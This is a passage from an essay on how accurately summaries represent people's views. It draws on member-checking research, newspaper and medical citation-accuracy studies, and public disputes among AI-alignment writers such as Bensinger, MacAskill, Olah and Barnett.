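People have several reasons to approve a poor account of themselves or to object to a good one. Birt and colleagues relay Sue Estroff's warning that patients may accept whatever a researcher tells them, as they accept a doctor's decisions about treatment. They add that disagreeing is harder with the researcher in the room, and harder still for a lone dissenter in a group. They sent their own document by post, which removed some of that pressure, and stressed in the covering letter that the results weren't final.

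A person who disagrees with a summary may not say so clearly. Madill and Sullivan (2017) studied the difficult moments in three member-checking conversations from psychology projects and found that participants sometimes challenged the researcher and sometimes were ambivalent. A summariser who counts only objections will record an ambivalent answer as acceptance. Asking which sentence the person would change first is a simple way to follow up a half-hearted yes.

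People revise accurate accounts to protect their image. Several of Hagens's interviewees were uncomfortable about the grammar of their speech, which is usually bad in a word-for-word transcript. Others may delete a passage because it reflects poorly on them. Some requests concern emphasis or privacy. One patient interviewed for *Experiences of cancer care during COVID-19* (2021) asked the researchers to emphasise her fears about the virus, and another wanted small changes so that nobody could identify her or her family. Both requests were reasonable, but neither shows that the original transcript was wrong.

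A person may also no longer hold the view. Birt and colleagues note that participants can use a review to remove passages that no longer represent their experience, and the review may come months after the interview. If a researcher strikes out a sentence, the summariser needs to know whether it misreports what she wrote or reports a view she has since given up. A misreport needs correcting, but a view she has given up may only need a date, as with the invented researcher Lind, who wanted "believes" changed to "wrote in 2023".

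### Newspaper sources and scientists as judges

Since 1936, researchers have measured newspaper accuracy by sending stories to people quoted in them and asking them to mark the errors. Stray reproduces a table of eight such surveys from the United States, in which 41% to 61% of stories had at least one error.

The largest survey is Scott Maier's, published in 2005. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes its design and compares its results with newer European ones. Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers, each to one main source, and got 3,287 back. Sources found a factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong name, in 48% of the returned stories. The figure rises to 61% with subjective errors included, according to a book chapter by Porlezza and Russ-Mohl. A subjective error is something misleading in a story whose facts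 may all be correct, such as missing essential information or a quotation out of context. In Switzerland, 504 of 1,000 sources replied, and they found a factual error in 60% of the stories.

Far fewer of these errors seem to be serious. Maier's sources rated each one from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and factual errors averaged 2.8. That average doesn't show what share of stories were badly wrong, because a mixture of 1s and 7s can produce the same average as a lot of 3s. In a 2009 Irish study, which Porlezza and colleagues also describe, only 3.4% of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious. The Irish researchers also checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29. The two results are compatible, since the people quoted may not be bothered by most real errors.

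Sources did care about being misrepresented. In the American data, they found stories less credible when the subjective errors were worse (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was weaker for factual errors, at −0.46. Sources still rated the newspapers' credibility at 5.1 out of 7 on average.

These surveys rely on the source's judgment of what counts as an error. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested that judgment against the reporters' own. Sources had found errors in 47% of 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California. Tillinghast took 200 of their complaints, leaving out those about headlines, to the reporters who had written the stories, and the reporters disputed 78%. They disputed 54% of the complaints about objective matters, such as numbers and spellings, and 95% of those about omissions, misquotations and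 emphasis. Tillinghast concluded that much of what people call error is a difference of opinion.

Reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints, while younger ones accepted 14%, and it's unlikely that sources were that much worse at judging younger reporters' stories. But sources aren't neutral either. Tillinghast warns in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* that some sources judge even factual matters by their own version of what ought to be. Porlezza and colleagues also cite an older finding that sources are less critical of reporters they know personally. In a field as small as AI alignment, summarisers and researchers often know each other, so researchers probably endorse some summaries too generously.

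Sources who find a mistake rarely mention it unless someone asks. Slate reported on an analysis in which Maier's sources had identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, but only about 130 of those sources had told the newspaper. A summariser therefore can't take a researcher's silence as approval.

Scientists who read news about their own research are more demanding. In two American studies from the 1970s, 8.8% and 29.4% of scientists rated the story about their work as free of errors. *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* ("How the news media construct scientific reality", Chang, 2013) combined scientists' ratings with an independent check. Two coders compared 224 Taiwanese newspaper stories about health research with the original papers, looking for mistakes and omissions in details such as the journal's name, the method, and whether the subjects were people or animals. The scientists judged whether the journalists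 had misinterpreted their research, and 127 returned usable answers. Two others declined because they knew the journalists.

For each type of misinterpretation Chang asked about, between 27% and 38% of the scientists found it. One type was false inference, such as when a paper reports that migraine is associated with depression and the newspaper reports that migraine causes depression. Another was overgeneralisation, such as when a story leaves out that everyone in a diet study was healthy and exercised regularly.

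Chang found that the coders' results explained only 9% of the variation in the scientists' overall accuracy ratings. Adding the scientists' own complaints raised this to 64%. Some of that increase was inevitable, because a scientist who has just ticked several complaints is unlikely to give a high overall rating. The increase still suggests that a story can get the checkable details right and leave the scientist feeling misrepresented. Chang also worries that scientists may hold stories about their own specialty to a stricter standard than other science news, which would have the opposite effect to politeness.

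### Checking claims against the source

Medical researchers have directly measured how accurately journal articles represent the works they cite, by checking the articles against those works. They use "quotation" for any claim that an article supports with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% contained a major error, meaning the cited work didn't support the claim at all.

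In one of the major errors, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited works that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some secondary quotations, where an article cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source.

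The estimate is an average of very different results. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new, similar study could plausibly find an error rate between 5% and 46%. They also estimated the number of quotations in 22 studies that had counted only references. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest, so the combined figure may be too low. They found no sign that accuracy had improved over four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), by the same two researchers, describes what was probably the first study. Of the 300 references it covered, 15% contained errors and 6.3% were judged seriously misleading.

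These rates apply to single claims, while the newspaper figures apply to whole stories. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that a text with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the 8.0% rate for major errors, a summary of ten claims would have a 57% chance of containing at least one if errors were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because one misreading can spoil several sentences and errors therefore tend to cluster. Longer newspaper stories were also more likely to contain errors. Tillinghast's sources found them in 40% of stories shorter than 10 inches and 63% of those longer than 20 inches. Readers therefore learn very little about how good a long summary is from a report that it contains "an error".

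An independent checker and the person described notice different things. The checker compares each claim with the source and doesn't need to remember the work. A surgeon who wrote about 42 abscesses years ago might easily read "42 patients" and let it pass. The surgeon would be quicker to notice if an article used the paper to recommend an operation the surgeon had never meant to recommend. If the paper itself contained a misprint, a checker would approve a summary that copied it, but the paper's author might recognise the mistake.

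Asking the author can also produce complaints that the text doesn't support, because the author reads the summary knowing what they meant, including qualifications they never wrote down. *A Question of Accuracy* (1990) compared news stories about hazards with the published research and found that most of the stories contained an error of omission, emphasis or fact. The comparison could find these errors because the qualifications were in the papers. A summariser could not have known about a qualification that exists only in the author's head, although including it will improve the summary.

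### What carries over to a summary of an argument

Hagens's advice applies with little change. A summariser should compare every sentence with the source before contacting the researcher, then ask her the questions only she can answer, such as whether an inference is hers and whether the summary gives an argument the right weight. In the American newspaper survey, sources' most common complaint was missing essential information, which they reported in 28% of stories. This is another reason to ask the researcher for her own list of important points before she sees the draft.

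The version from before the review is also worth keeping. An interviewee usually has a right to withdraw a comment, and readers then never see it. But a researcher's published claim stays published even if she abandons it, so a summariser can report the old claim with its date and the correction next to it. Comparing the versions also shows whether the researcher fixed the summariser's mistakes or improved her own argument.

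Some problems with member checking mostly go away when the summary is about one person. Participants struggle to judge findings that combine dozens of anonymous interviews, but a researcher can judge each sentence that begins with her name. Deference is probably a smaller problem too, at least among people whose work involves arguing. Yudkowsky and Ngo raised eight objections to the 24 sentences Shah attributed to them, while Birt's patients objected to almost nothing. Junior researchers may still defer to senior ones, and might answer a third person more frankly.

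These error rates don't apply directly to summaries of a researcher's views, because many newspaper errors concern names, dates and numbers, and many medical citations support a single fact. An argument has premises, inferences and degrees of confidence. Complaints about these are closer to the complaints about emphasis, nearly all of which Tillinghast's reporters rejected. A summariser and a researcher should expect to disagree sometimes about whether a sentence is an error. When they do, the summariser can print the researcher's objection, as Karnofsky printed Soares's comments.

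## Endorsements and corrections made in public after publication

When a summariser reports that someone approved a draft, readers usually have to take it on trust. If the person responds in public instead, anyone can read what they said. But some people will have read the summary and moved on before the response appears.

### Olah endorses an account of his views

In November 2019, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which described how Olah thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could make advanced AI safer. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and Hubinger thought nobody had properly recorded Olah's views on safety. Hubinger went back and forth with Olah a lot while writing the post, but he warned readers that all of it was his interpretation of what Olah believes, "not necessarily what he actually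 believes".

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists four benefits that Olah hoped for, in his order of importance:

- Developers could inspect an AI before releasing it, and start again if it had learned the wrong thing.
- They could design systems by understanding why they work, instead of trying things until a test score improves.
- They could give an AI feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work.
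- They could build a "microscope AI", which learns to predict data but takes no actions. People would look inside it to find out what it had learned, then decide for themselves what to do.

Olah responded in the comments under Hubinger's post, calling it "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and thanking him for writing it. He then corrected the attribution, writing that if the ideas seemed new to people in alignment, the credit belonged more to a community loosely clustered around Distill, a machine-learning journal he had founded, than to him. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the microscope idea, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

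Hubinger had already told readers, at Olah's request, that colleagues informed Olah's thinking, and he had mentioned a related article by Carter and Nielsen. But the post says that Olah "calls" the idea microscope AI and never mentions Cammarata, so a reader would probably assume that Olah had invented the name. Checking whether Olah believes each sentence wouldn't reveal this problem, because he believes in the idea and uses the name. To get the credit right, a summariser has to ask where the ideas came from.

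Olah's endorsement is worth taking seriously. He had discussed the material with Hubinger at length, and he corrected the credit for a term, so he had probably read the post with some care. He also signed up to the forum and answered questions, which filled in parts of his view that the post had left out. For example, Hubinger had reported Olah's bet that interpretability would do more good than harm even if it sped up AI development, and Olah added that he would be a bit more cautious if it seemed to be speeding up development already.

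Another reader asked what the post meant by translating a neural network into code that was "faithful" to it. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, replied that replacing the network with the code should not affect the final accuracy. Goh had discussed this answer with Olah but said he couldn't claim to represent him. His reply is therefore stronger evidence of Olah's view than a stranger's guess would be, but weaker than a statement from Olah himself.

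Olah's endorsement, "pretty accurate," applies to a long post as a whole, and he didn't say which parts were less accurate. The post also includes some of Hubinger's own views. Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they approached human ability, then harder as they developed concepts unfamiliar to people. Hubinger added that "in my opinion" the later difficulty might disappear if people used AI to help inspect the networks. Nothing in Olah's comment suggests that he agreed with this.

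The word "present" ties the endorsement to November 2019. Some of the views in the post depend heavily on that date, such as Olah's expectation that interpretability would produce impressive results over the next few years. Hubinger later added a note directing readers to newer research by Olah's team, but the note doesn't extend the endorsement beyond 2019. Other writers kept linking to the post until at least January 2026, having started in December 2019. Anyone citing it now would need a more recent source to write "Olah thinks" rather than "in 2019, Olah thought".

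About a year after the post appeared, Daniel Filan reviewed it for LessWrong's retrospective on 2019 posts. He began by saying that Olah's comment indicates the post is a good summary of Olah's views. This inference was reasonable, and it let Filan spend the rest of his review on whether those views were right.

Filan had doubts about microscope AI. In the couple of years that superhuman Go programs had been available, players had learned a lot from their moves and estimates of who was winning, but as far as he knew, nobody had discovered anything new about Go by looking inside them. He also thought the post gave too little evidence that people could understand powerful AI systems at all. Filan could disagree with Olah on these points without worrying that he was only disagreeing with Hubinger's summary of Olah's views.

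### Bensinger guesses what MacAskill believes

In 2025, MacAskill posted a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X. The book argues that superhuman AI would predictably kill everyone and that governments must stop the race to build it. MacAskill thought the arguments were weak. He wrote that the book skipped over a crucial period in which people could use moderately capable AI to help align the next, stronger generation. He called the policy proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, but he also wrote that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important".

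In his reply on LessWrong, Bensinger gave his best guess at MacAskill's views, hedged with phrases such as "as far as I can tell". He tried to work out what MacAskill would have to believe for his position to make sense. The list included the beliefs that alignment is fairly easy, that there will be enough time to solve it, and that even the least cautious AI companies will be competent or others will stop them. Bensinger thought it would be hard to be more than 90% confident in the whole list, which would leave at least a 10% chance of disaster.

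MacAskill eventually replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him, and went through the errors he considered most severe. In his answers, "compute" means the computing power used to build and run AI, and an "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

| What Bensinger attributed to MacAskill | What MacAskill answered |
|---|---|
| He is more or less calling on governments to sit back and let the race happen. | He really doesn't think that. |
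| He thinks AI that does AI research won't speed things up too much before alignment is solved. | He expects massive acceleration and considers it the key challenge, but sees a grain of truth in the claim. |
| He thinks it's a bad idea for governments to monitor compute. | He definitely disagrees. It seems great to him for society to have more options. |
| He trusts the people who build superintelligence to use their power wisely. | He definitely disagrees. He expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes fine. |
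| He wants humanity to put all its eggs in one basket. | He definitely disagrees, and thinks this describes the book's position better than his. |
| He thinks everything will be totally fine if current trends in AI progress continue. | This isn't true, though he is more optimistic about takeover than many people. |
| He advocates racing to build superintelligence as fast as possible. | This isn't true, and he has written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion. He again sees a grain of truth. |

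The claim about acceleration has some truth in it, because MacAskill expects a smaller intelligence explosion than some other people do. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates would happen in one year. Others expect ten years' worth or more. He still gave a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. Bensinger's phrase "too much" doesn't convey these estimates, because someone could consider five years of progress in one year either modest or terrifying.

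There is also some truth in the point about timing. MacAskill was unsure whether speeding up AI development now would be good or bad, and he tended to change his mind about it. When he replied, he leaned towards thinking it would be mildly good. An earlier intelligence explosion would have less compute available, which would limit how far software improvements could go. Society would also recognize the problem sooner and have more time to invest in aligning stronger systems.

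MacAskill leaned slightly towards going faster now but wanted to go slower during the explosion. Bensinger summarized this as support for going as fast as possible throughout. But a reader who saw only the words "also not true" might conclude that MacAskill wanted to slow down immediately, which is wrong too. When someone rejects an attribution, it helps to ask what they believe instead.

MacAskill admitted that one of his sentences was badly worded. He had quoted the book's demand that it become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, then dismissed "the positive proposal" as unlikely and potentially harmful. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that this literally meant rejecting any law against charging ahead. Habryka thought it very unlikely that MacAskill meant that, and that he was probably rejecting an immediate worldwide ban enforced with crude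 tools. MacAskill confirmed that this clarification was correct.

Bensinger therefore had some support in the text for thinking that MacAskill opposed most regulation. The review didn't say that MacAskill opposed monitoring compute. Bensinger inferred this because he considered monitoring the book's main policy proposal and assumed that such a sweeping dismissal must include it.

MacAskill was also somewhat sympathetic to the complaint that his review lacked a sense of alarm, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. Bensinger said he would have felt dramatically more positive about the review if MacAskill had added one sentence from another commenter, that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". MacAskill repeated the sentence in his reply and said he was very happy to agree with it. Agreeing with it took far less effort than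 correcting seven attributions, and gave readers definite information about what he believed.

He didn't respond individually to every claim on Bensinger's list; for instance, he didn't separately address whether he thinks AI companies are competent. He limited himself to the worst misunderstandings and said he probably wouldn't reply again, so his silence about the other claims doesn't show that he agrees with them.

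### Shlegeris makes a better guess

Before MacAskill replied, Shlegeris had told Bensinger that his account was a straw man, and had offered his own guess at what MacAskill believed. He said he wasn't confident that he knew exactly. His main claims can be compared with MacAskill's reply:

- Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill put the chance of AI takeover at about 5% and considered that far too high. MacAskill said he had given a range of 1% to 10% on a podcast, though it depended on what exactly people meant by the risk.
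- Shlegeris thought MacAskill found the situation pretty scary. MacAskill called it "f-ing crazy".
- Shlegeris thought MacAskill wanted to prevent takeover, including through regulation. MacAskill favoured trying many technical and governance measures at once, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion.
- Shlegeris thought MacAskill considered it extremely dangerous to rush through superintelligence. This fits MacAskill's wish to slow the explosion, but gives no hint that he leaned towards mildly faster progress now.
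- Shlegeris thought MacAskill considered AI companies reckless and incompetent, given the stakes. MacAskill's reply neither confirmed nor denied this.

Shlegeris summarized MacAskill's views much better than Bensinger did. MacAskill's reply supports Shlegeris's first four claims, with one important omission, but he accepted none of Bensinger's seven attributions as written.

However, this wasn't a clean test of prediction, because MacAskill had already seen the guess he was being compared with when he replied. Bensinger had published the conversation with Shlegeris before then, and MacAskill quoted from it. Shlegeris later added a more detailed reading of the review to the conversation, and that addition shouldn't count as part of the original prediction.

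Shlegeris also had an advantage, because he knew MacAskill and had talked to him about AI risk. He could hardly have got a figure of 5% from the words "enormously important". But he thought the review alone showed that Bensinger's summary was unfair, and said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had reached much the same view.

After talking to Shlegeris, Bensinger made another guess. He now thought that MacAskill mostly agreed with the parts of MIRI's position that MIRI cares about most: that the situation is crazy, that the companies are wildly irresponsible, that a slowdown would be good in principle, and that governments should monitor compute extensively. This time he stressed that MacAskill hadn't confirmed any of it.

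The new guess was closer to MacAskill's view, but it may have overcorrected. He wanted the option of a slowdown later, which is compatible with opposing one now. He was also fairly agnostic about whether it was good for the world that Yudkowsky and Soares were promoting their message so loudly.

### How the misreading happened

Bensinger told Shlegeris that he had relied mostly on the review and hadn't talked to MacAskill enough or read enough of his other writing on AI. He said he still partly associated MacAskill with what he took to be an earlier version of him, who wasn't very worried about near-term catastrophes and wanted effective altruism to slowly nudge long-term social trends. MacAskill asked which version this was, and said that preventing near-term catastrophes was a top cause even in *Doing Good Better*, his early book about effective altruism.

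This picture of MacAskill affected how Bensinger read the line about takeover being "enormously important", which hadn't stood out to him. He thought it might be a polite way of saying that takeover had a one in 10,000 chance but was still among the most serious risks society faces. He also suspected that MacAskill had included it to make his criticism of the book more persuasive by showing that he wasn't a complete sceptic. Later, Bensinger wondered whether this was simply how an Oxford philosopher would describe an emergency.

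Someone could write that sentence whether they put the chance of takeover at one in 10,000 or at 5%, so a reader will tend to rely on what they already thought of the author. Bensinger already thought of MacAskill as unusually optimistic.

Shlegeris suggested a more general cause, which is that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "my plan is Y, and it guarantees success", even when Y is only a claim about how the world works. MacAskill had described a sequence in which people align a fairly weak AI, then work with it to align a stronger one, and so on. Bensinger said this "certainly sounds like a proposal that we advance AI as fast as possible". Another commenter replied that MacAskill was pointing out a weakness in the book's argument and hadn't recommended that anyone rush.

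A summariser can guard against this mistake by checking whether each sentence in the source is a prediction or a recommendation. For example, someone can believe the prediction "People will probably have AI help with alignment" and still want a treaty in case it turns out to be false.

Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, but he partly blamed the review. He accused MacAskill of being cagey about his views and said MacAskill could easily have prevented the misunderstanding. He still expected most people to form roughly the impression he had, and not to guess that MacAskill found the situation scary or the companies reckless. MacAskill replied that he hadn't meant to be cagey and had stated his views clearly elsewhere. Shlegeris disagreed with Bensinger too.

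MacAskill's concession about the missing alarm suggests that ordinary readers may well have underestimated his concern, but that is a smaller mistake than believing he wants governments to do nothing. Habryka strongly disliked the review and still didn't think MacAskill held the views that Bensinger gave him. However, people who comment on LessWrong know more about MacAskill than most readers on X, so their reactions don't show what most people thought. One could easily find out by showing the review to 50 people who had never heard of MacAskill and asking whether he would let governments monitor compute.

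Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, had noticed before publication that Bensinger's draft didn't match the position he had seen in MacAskill's post. He warned Bensinger that readers would wonder why MIRI was treating MacAskill as an extremist, and would probably think it was attacking a straw man. But he didn't push very hard, because he knew that MacAskill and MIRI had some history and assumed that Bensinger was drawing on knowledge Harms lacked.

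Other people at MIRI objected to the same part of Bensinger's draft. He made some revisions, but later said they obviously weren't sufficient. Several reviewers read his draft, but they could only tell him that it didn't sound like MacAskill. Shah sent his draft to the people it described, Yudkowsky and Ngo, who were able to say what was wrong and suggest better wording in a morning.

Harms apologised to MacAskill for not objecting more strongly, and Bensinger also apologised. Harms had broadly liked the review, which had changed his mind about whether an imperfectly aligned AI must always be catastrophic. He also basically agreed with MacAskill's proposal to try everything at once, as long as "everything" included shutting down the most advanced training runs. He wished the review had given more prominence to MacAskill's support for being able to slow down, and worried that MacAskill wasn't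 really pushing for it.

Bensinger decided that he should have asked MacAskill to choose between positions instead of guessing which one he held. He might have asked whether MacAskill wanted governments to be able to halt AI development later. If MacAskill said yes, Bensinger could have asked what governments should do now to make a halt possible. If MacAskill said no, Bensinger could have asked what should happen if alignment turned out to be harder than MacAskill expected. Bensinger could have criticised either answer without first attributing one to MacAskill.

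### The complaint from the other side

Bensinger also complained that MacAskill had strawmanned MIRI "a dozen different ways" and that nobody seemed to care. He said this didn't excuse his own mistake.

One of his examples concerned whether present-day alignment research can help with superintelligence. He wrote that people often take the book to mean that such work is irrelevant, when the book's actual view is that it's insufficient. MacAskill responded to the corrected version by asking how anyone could be confident enough that the work would be insufficient, even with help from AI and extra time, to conclude that only a worldwide moratorium could make a difference. This is a better question, because the book's authors can't answer it just by saying that he misread them.

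Habryka's comment correctly explained MacAskill's badly worded sentence, but it contained a misleading phrase about the book's proposals, which led to another correction. Habryka had described the book's tools as including a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. A commenter replied that this was a straw man, because the book suggests eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring. Anyone with more chips could keep them but would have to show that they weren't using them to work towards superintelligence.

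Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book, although Bensinger often writes "we" when he discusses it. He works closely with them, so his objections are good evidence that MacAskill got something wrong. But only the two authors can say whether a summary states their view.

Shlegeris defended MacAskill's review for concentrating on the claim the book emphasizes most, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Bensinger accepted this, but thought MacAskill should also have told readers how much he and the authors agreed on. A review can describe a book's central claim correctly and still give readers a poor idea of how much the reviewer agrees with the book.

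### Describing a group that nobody speaks for

In 2026, Bensinger got into another dispute, this time over a description of a group. Someone on X had asked him what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. He wrote a quick answer in the thread, then turned it into a separate post without adding the context.

He attributed a set of views to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". Dario is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Open Phil is Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that is now called Coefficient Giving. In short, Bensinger said that these people believed the following:

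1. AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist shouldn't speculate about new dangers that nobody can observe yet.
2. People who doubt that alignment is possible have to prove it, whereas people who want international agreements have to prove that governments can cooperate.
3. People who worry about AI should play down their concerns so that they can gain allies and influence.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this wasn't true. He pointed out that Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had called the situation terrifying and put the chance of doom at 50%. Amodei had said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

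Bensinger answered that few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant, and that Amodei had only given the number because someone asked him on stage. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average public statement, giving more weight to those it had tried hardest to publicise. The two men were partly arguing about different things. A single candid quotation can show that Amodei is worried, but someone would have to collect a fair sample of Anthropic's statements to find out whether it usually tells the public so.

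Bensinger also said he had never expected the leaders of Anthropic or Open Philanthropy to endorse his list as written. He had worded it to show what he thought was wrong with their views, hoping to wake some of them up. In his reply to Shlegeris, he called part of the description "needlessly confusing and sloppy" and admitted that he had been "sarcastically embedding" his criticisms in his summaries.

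This falls well short of the standard Bensinger recommended in 2022, which was to describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly. His second item starts with a view someone might honestly hold, that the United States and China are unlikely to reach an agreement. It then adds that, since governments can't cooperate, there is no harm in making cooperation even harder. Hardly anyone would agree with that addition, and a reader can't tell which part came from the people he was describing.

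Habryka thought the post was somewhat unfair but pointed to something real. He argued that summaries often don't need to pass an ideological Turing test, although the writer should warn readers when a summary isn't meant to. A critic may well want to point out a consequence that the other side denies. Writing "their position implies" would be clearer than "they think", because the people described can then reject the inference without disowning a belief.

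Even if Bensinger had left out the sarcasm, it isn't clear who could have approved the list. Shlegeris considered the first item a reasonable, simplified account of what Anthropic's leaders think, and the second a somewhat reasonable accusation against them. He said neither described the people who had worked on the risk of misaligned AI at Open Philanthropy, including Karnofsky, and he thought the third item didn't describe either group well.

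Habryka replied that Shlegeris had the wrong people in mind. Habryka thought Bensinger mainly meant Anthropic's leaders, along with the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shlegeris answered that those people also disagree with one another. He doubted that Amodei holds the view that opens the first item, that AI will become vastly superhuman soon.

A description of a group can fit none of its members even if each part of it is popular. Suppose that shares a, b and c of a group hold three views. The share that holds all three can be as low as

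max(0, a + b + c − 2).

If 70% of the group hold each of the three views, as few as 10% may hold all three. If 60% hold each view, there may be nobody who holds all three. Bensinger presented his items as one outlook, so he would have needed evidence that the same people held all of them.

Alexander had a similar problem when he criticised what he took to be MIRI's communications strategy of undermining effective altruists. Shlegeris replied that Bensinger and Yudkowsky say false things about effective altruists out of anger, but not as part of a strategy. Alexander withdrew the claim. He had assumed that if enough of MIRI's communications staff said something in a serious tone, it was on some level MIRI's position, and Yudkowsky had told him that it wasn't. He also tried to narrow his other objections to the people he meant, but couldn't find a word for them that didn't include others he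 liked.

Olah had seen this risk when he credited the community around Distill, adding that not everyone in it would agree with him and that nobody should take him to be speaking for them. A summariser describing a group can avoid much of this problem by naming a few people, quoting each, and asking each about the sentence that describes their view. For a larger group, a short survey would show how many people hold each view and how many hold all of them.

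### How far corrections travel

Most mistaken summaries probably never get a public correction. Newspaper sources rarely report the errors they find, and researchers who see a bad summary of their views may be just as reluctant to complain, especially if they expect a long argument.

The 2025 exchange gives a rough idea of what happens when someone does reply. According to Bensinger, X showed more than 100,000 views for MacAskill's review. Bensinger urged MacAskill to say "loud stuff" to clear things up for his readers on X. MacAskill then published a long clarification as a comment on Bensinger's post, so people had to scroll past the post to find it. We can't tell from view counts how many of the review's readers later saw the comment.

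Bensinger made the correction easier to find by adding a note at the top of his post saying that he might have misunderstood MacAskill. He later added that MacAskill had replied below. But the copy he posted on a second forum had only the earlier note, which promised a link if MacAskill ever responded, even though MacAskill had posted his reply there too. Anyone who corrects a summary should list the places where it appeared and update them all.

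It also matters how quickly the note goes up. Let f be the share of a post's eventual readers who see it before the correction, and r the share of those early readers who come back or hear about the correction in some other way. If everyone who arrives later reads the note, the correction reaches

(1 − f) + f × r

of the readers. Suppose that 5% of early readers find out. If 60% of the audience has already read the post when the note appears, the correction reaches 43% of them in total. If only 20% have read it, the correction reaches 81%. These numbers are invented, but forum posts tend to get much of their attention in the first few days, and MacAskill apologised for how long he had taken to respond. A summariser who hears an objection can add a note immediately, as Bensinger did after Habryka's comment, without waiting for the person summarised to confirm it.

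The 2026 dispute started on X, but Alexander withdrew his claim about MIRI in a LessWrong comment, and Bensinger also apologised to Shlegeris on LessWrong. People who followed the argument only on X could easily have missed both. Bensinger did post his long reply to Alexander on X, where it was more likely to reach the original audience.

Other writers sometimes quote a researcher's public corrections. A later critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, quoted MacAskill's description of his own position from the reply to Bensinger and agreed with it. The description was easy to reuse because it was only a few sentences long and made sense without the rest of the argument. His answers to the individual attributions are much harder to quote, because "definitely disagree" makes no sense without the claim he was rejecting.

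## When the written record and the author's own account conflict

MacAskill could correct Bensinger by saying what he thinks now. A dispute about what someone thought ten years ago is harder to settle, because the summariser may point to a passage, its author may answer "I never claimed that", and each has some evidence.

The author's endorsement can't settle a conflict between the written record and their own account, because people forget what they used to believe, and someone whose views changed gradually may never have noticed. If a prediction now looks wrong, its author also has a reason to prefer a reading in which they never made it.

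Summarisers may also misread a text by missing the context of a passage, or by searching old work for the answer to a question nobody was asking when it was written. A critic who has publicly accused an author of a mistake has as much reason to defend their reading as the author has to reject it.

All of this came up in an argument about what MIRI's researchers used to say about human values and machines.

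### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The argument is easy to misread, because people use similar words for three different achievements:

- A system understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of.
- People have specified human values if they have something they can consult, such as a program, that rates outcomes roughly as a person would.
- A system is motivated by human values if it acts to promote them.

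A system could understand human values without being motivated by them, as a con artist can know exactly what a victim wants. It could also understand them without giving anyone a specification, because it might lie or refuse to answer.

Bensinger gave a reason to expect that giving an AI good motives will be much harder than giving it understanding. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and whatever improves its reasoning about one subject tends to help with others. But a system that cares too little about people can still be excellent at astrophysics, so getting better at astrophysics won't make it care more. One commenter objected that developers can reward the behaviour they want, which would correct bad preferences much as failed predictions correct false beliefs.

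### The passages Barnett relied on

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That October, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger somewhat more hopeful. It usually did what people meant, even when they literally said something else, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

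He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to have trouble merely understanding them. His claim was that MIRI used to consider both specification and motivation hard, and that its researchers now talked as if they had only ever worried about motivation. He relied mainly on these passages:

- Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), wrote that a finite description, though not a small one, would cover "all the judgments you would make". Barnett took the problem to be getting those judgments out of a person and into a wish.
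- In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong goal.
- In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI, and explained that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.
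- In the same talk, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values, and in connecting it correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions.

The last passage is probably Barnett's best evidence. Soares named two jobs, and he would have had little reason to mention the first if he thought only the second was difficult.

Barnett also quoted passages that count against a cruder reading. MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that developers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, not only make it smart enough to work them out. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger described a superintelligence that fully understands our values but keeps acting on the flawed goal its programmers gave it.

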